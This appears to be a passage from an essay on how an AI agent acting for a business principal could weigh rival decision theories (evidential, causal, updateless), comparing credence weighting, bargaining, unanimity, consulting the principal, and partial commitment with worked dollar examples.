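Weighting decision theories requires a common scale. This is hard for researchers who study moral uncertainty, because it is unclear how to compare the stakes under a theory about rights with the stakes under a theory about welfare. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the problem is easier for decision theories. EDT and CDT differ in which probabilities they use, not in how good they take the outcomes to be, so both can use the chooser's own values, measured in dollars for a principal who wants profit.

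One might object that this scale favours EDT, since only EDT's stakes grow with the number of similar choosers. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case where EDT's stakes shrink. A transparent box holds $10,000 for charity, and a 99% accurate predictor has put $20,000 in an opaque box if she expected one-boxing. The chooser's evil twin makes the same choice with half the money and gives it to a cause that undoes as much good as the same sum would do for charity. CDT's stakes stay at $10,000, but EDT's fall from $9,600 to $4,800.

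Updateless reasoning is harder to fit on the scale. Once the early motors have arrived, paying the bonus is 5 worse than keeping it under CDT. Under updateless reasoning, the policy of paying is 35.5 better than the alternative, but that figure is an average that includes situations where the supplier never rushed. If the two figures count equally, the agent should pay once its credence in updateless reasoning exceeds 5/40.5, or about 12%. But a causal decision theorist would deny that gains averaged over situations that didn't happen should be weighed against money still in the account. Both figures are in dollars, but whether to compare them is close to what the theories disagree about.

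Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, raises a further objection to weighting moral theories by credence and stakes. A theory that almost nobody believes can determine the choice if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. Weighting decision theories this way has the same problem. When the stranger with the coin asks for his $100, weighting recommends paying if the agent's credence in updateless reasoning exceeds about 2%. If he says the prize for heads would have been $10 million instead of $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.002%. Once the coin has landed tails, he can name a larger prize without having to pay it. The agent can reply that a larger prize makes his story less believable, but this helps only if its doubts grow as fast as the prize does.

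If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many similar choosers, any credence in EDT above zero is again enough for the wager to favor EDT. To compare infinite totals, MacAskill and colleagues use a rule that compares expected value across larger and larger regions around the chooser. They acknowledge that this rule can rank one world above another merely because the same people, at the same levels of welfare, are in different places.

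A designer could avoid this by rescaling the theories to give them equal influence. Baker thinks rescaling discards too much. Someone torn between Peter Singer's demanding ethics of aid and Dudeism, a self-styled religion that advises taking it easy, should surely give more weight to aid, and rescaling would prevent that. In a choice between two acts, rescaling each theory's advantage to the same size moves every threshold to 50%. The agent would then risk a million doses for a stick of gum even if it thought CDT only slightly more likely than EDT.

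### A theory for choosing between theories

The weighting formula is itself a theory about how to choose, and an agent could doubt it. The agent might split its credence between weighting and the rule "follow the most likely theory". It would then need a third rule to combine those two, and a fourth to settle doubts about the third. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, finds that AI designers face a similar regress and argues that existing ways of stopping it are either too arbitrary or too hard to implement.

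Baker mentions that one could avoid the regress by saying that people should follow the correct decision theory whether or not they know which one it is. That may be true, but a designer can't build that rule into an agent without first picking a theory.

The regress often matters less in a particular deal. If the agent's credence in EDT is 60%, weighting the theories by credence and following the most likely theory both recommend disclosing the cost data, so the designer doesn't have to decide which rule is right. The two rules disagree only when the credence is between a third and a half, but since these credences are rough guesses, many agents could fall in that range.

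### Other rules for the same deal

Suppose the agent has 40% credence in EDT and 60% in CDT. If it weights the two theories by these credences, it should disclose, because 0.4 × 20 is more than 0.6 × 10.

An agent that follows the most likely theory withholds. This rule doesn't require a common scale for comparing stakes across theories, and nobody can change its answer by inventing enormous stakes. But the answer depends on how one counts theories. If the credences were 40% in CDT, 35% in EDT and 25% in FDT, CDT would be the most likely single theory, so the agent would withhold despite having 60% credence in theories that recommend disclosure.

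Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as if they were parties to a negotiation. Their method also works for decision theories. It chooses the option with the highest product of each theory's gain over some fallback, raised to the power of the credence in that theory. Let x be the chance that the agent discloses, and let the fallback be each theory's worst result. EDT's gain is proportional to x and CDT's to 1 − x, so the method maximises:

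x^0.4 × (1 − x)^0.6

This is highest when x is 0.4. With two options and this fallback, bargaining therefore amounts to tossing a coin weighted by credence. If each copy tosses its own coin, each company earns $18,000 on average, compared with $30,000 if both disclose and $10,000 if both withhold.

Bargaining works better across several choices. Suppose that on the same Friday the agent must also decide whether to pay a different supplier's bonus, and that its 40% credence is in updateless EDT, which recommends both disclosing and paying. In thousands of dollars:

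| What the agent does | Loss according to CDT | Gain according to updateless EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a weighted coin for each choice | 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 6 | 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 35.5 = 22.2 |
| Withholds the data and pays the bonus | 5 | 35.5 |

The last column assumes that the supplier can foresee how the coin for the bonus will land. The second row is better according to both theories, because it follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory. So the agent's behaviour depends on whether its designer groups the two choices together, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count against the method. The method also treats splitting a donation between two causes the same as tossing a coin for the whole sum, when each theory's value is proportional to the money. They doubt that people who like to split would be just as happy to toss the coin. They tentatively prefer weighting.

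Another rule is to act only where every theory agrees. No such act exists if the choice is simply to disclose or withhold. But the agent could suggest that both companies send their data to a third party, which releases them only if both sets arrive. Let q be the chance that the supplier's agent sends its data:

EU(send) under CDT = 30q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 20q

EU(don't send) under CDT = 10

CDT recommends sending if there is any chance that the other side will send, and EDT and FDT also recommend sending. Safe Pareto improvements are attractive for a similar reason. The obstacles are practical, since the supplier has to accept the arrangement and the third party has to recognise incomplete data.

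Finally, the agent could have asked the manager before her flight. Without asking, it expects disclosing to be worth 0.4 × $20,000 − 0.6 × $10,000 = $2,000 more than withholding. If she has a view and the agent learns it, the agent will disclose only if she accepts EDT, which raises the expected gain over withholding to 0.4 × $20,000 = $8,000. Her answer is therefore worth up to $6,000, far more than a few minutes of her time.

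Asking the principal about the deal itself is probably better than asking her about boxes, since she knows what her cost data are worth. If the agent uses boxes, it could ask how large the sure amount must be before she would take it. With a 90% accurate predictor, someone who switches at $80,000 is acting as if she had 10% credence in EDT, although she may just dislike risk. If she had no view before, she forms one by answering. The agent then has a good reason to follow her answer, because she has made a decision about her own money.

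### The trouble with keeping some promises

Hedging is particularly awkward when the benefit comes from being predictable. Suppose suppliers know only the probability r that an agent will pay an unenforceable bonus of 5. Their costs of rushing are spread evenly between 0 and 5, and each supplier rushes if it expects to gain. A share r of them will then rush:

Pump maker's expected profit = r × (50 − 5r)

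An agent that always pays earns 45, while one that pays at random with 40% probability earns 0.4 × 48 = 19.2. If every supplier's cost is 4, the agent that pays 40% of the time earns nothing, because no supplier rushes for less than an 80% chance of payment. An agent that paid slightly more than 80% of the time would earn almost 46, compared with 45 for always paying. Paying only sometimes can therefore be profitable if the agent chooses the probability to suit the counterparty, but its credences in decision theories are unrelated to a supplier's costs.

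With threats, a partial commitment can be worse than none. Only a refusal rate of at least 83% deters the stranger who threatens fake reviews, while always yielding costs 20 per threat. If the agent gives 40% credence to updateless reasoning and refuses 40% of the time, he still sends the threat:

Expected loss = 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 48 = 31.2

The company has the costs of refusing without the deterrence.

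An agent that weights by stakes avoids coin tosses but can still break promises. With 40% credence in updateless reasoning, it pays the bonus of 5, but if it had offered 20 for the same motors, it would keep the money. Using the earlier 90% accuracy, the policy of paying 20 is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 and the policy of keeping the money is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5, a difference of 22. On Friday the agent therefore weighs 0.4 × 22 = 8.8 for paying against 0.6 × 20 = 12 for keeping the money. A supplier who can predict this will rush for a bonus of 5 but not for one of 20.

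If the agent instead weighs the theories on Monday and the supplier hasn't yet made its prediction, CDT also favours a policy of paying, so both theories recommend it whatever the agent's credences. The hedge works here because the agent chooses a whole decision rule in advance, as in the updateless theories that MacDermott and colleagues describe.

The agent must still follow that rule on Friday, when CDT would recommend keeping the money. If it treats Monday's choice as final with no contract or deposit to enforce it, it is reasoning as an updateless agent would, even if it gave updateless reasoning only 10% credence. If it weighs the theories again on Friday, a majority credence in CDT can undo the commitment. Its credences can't determine when it should weigh the theories, so its designer or principal has to decide that separately.
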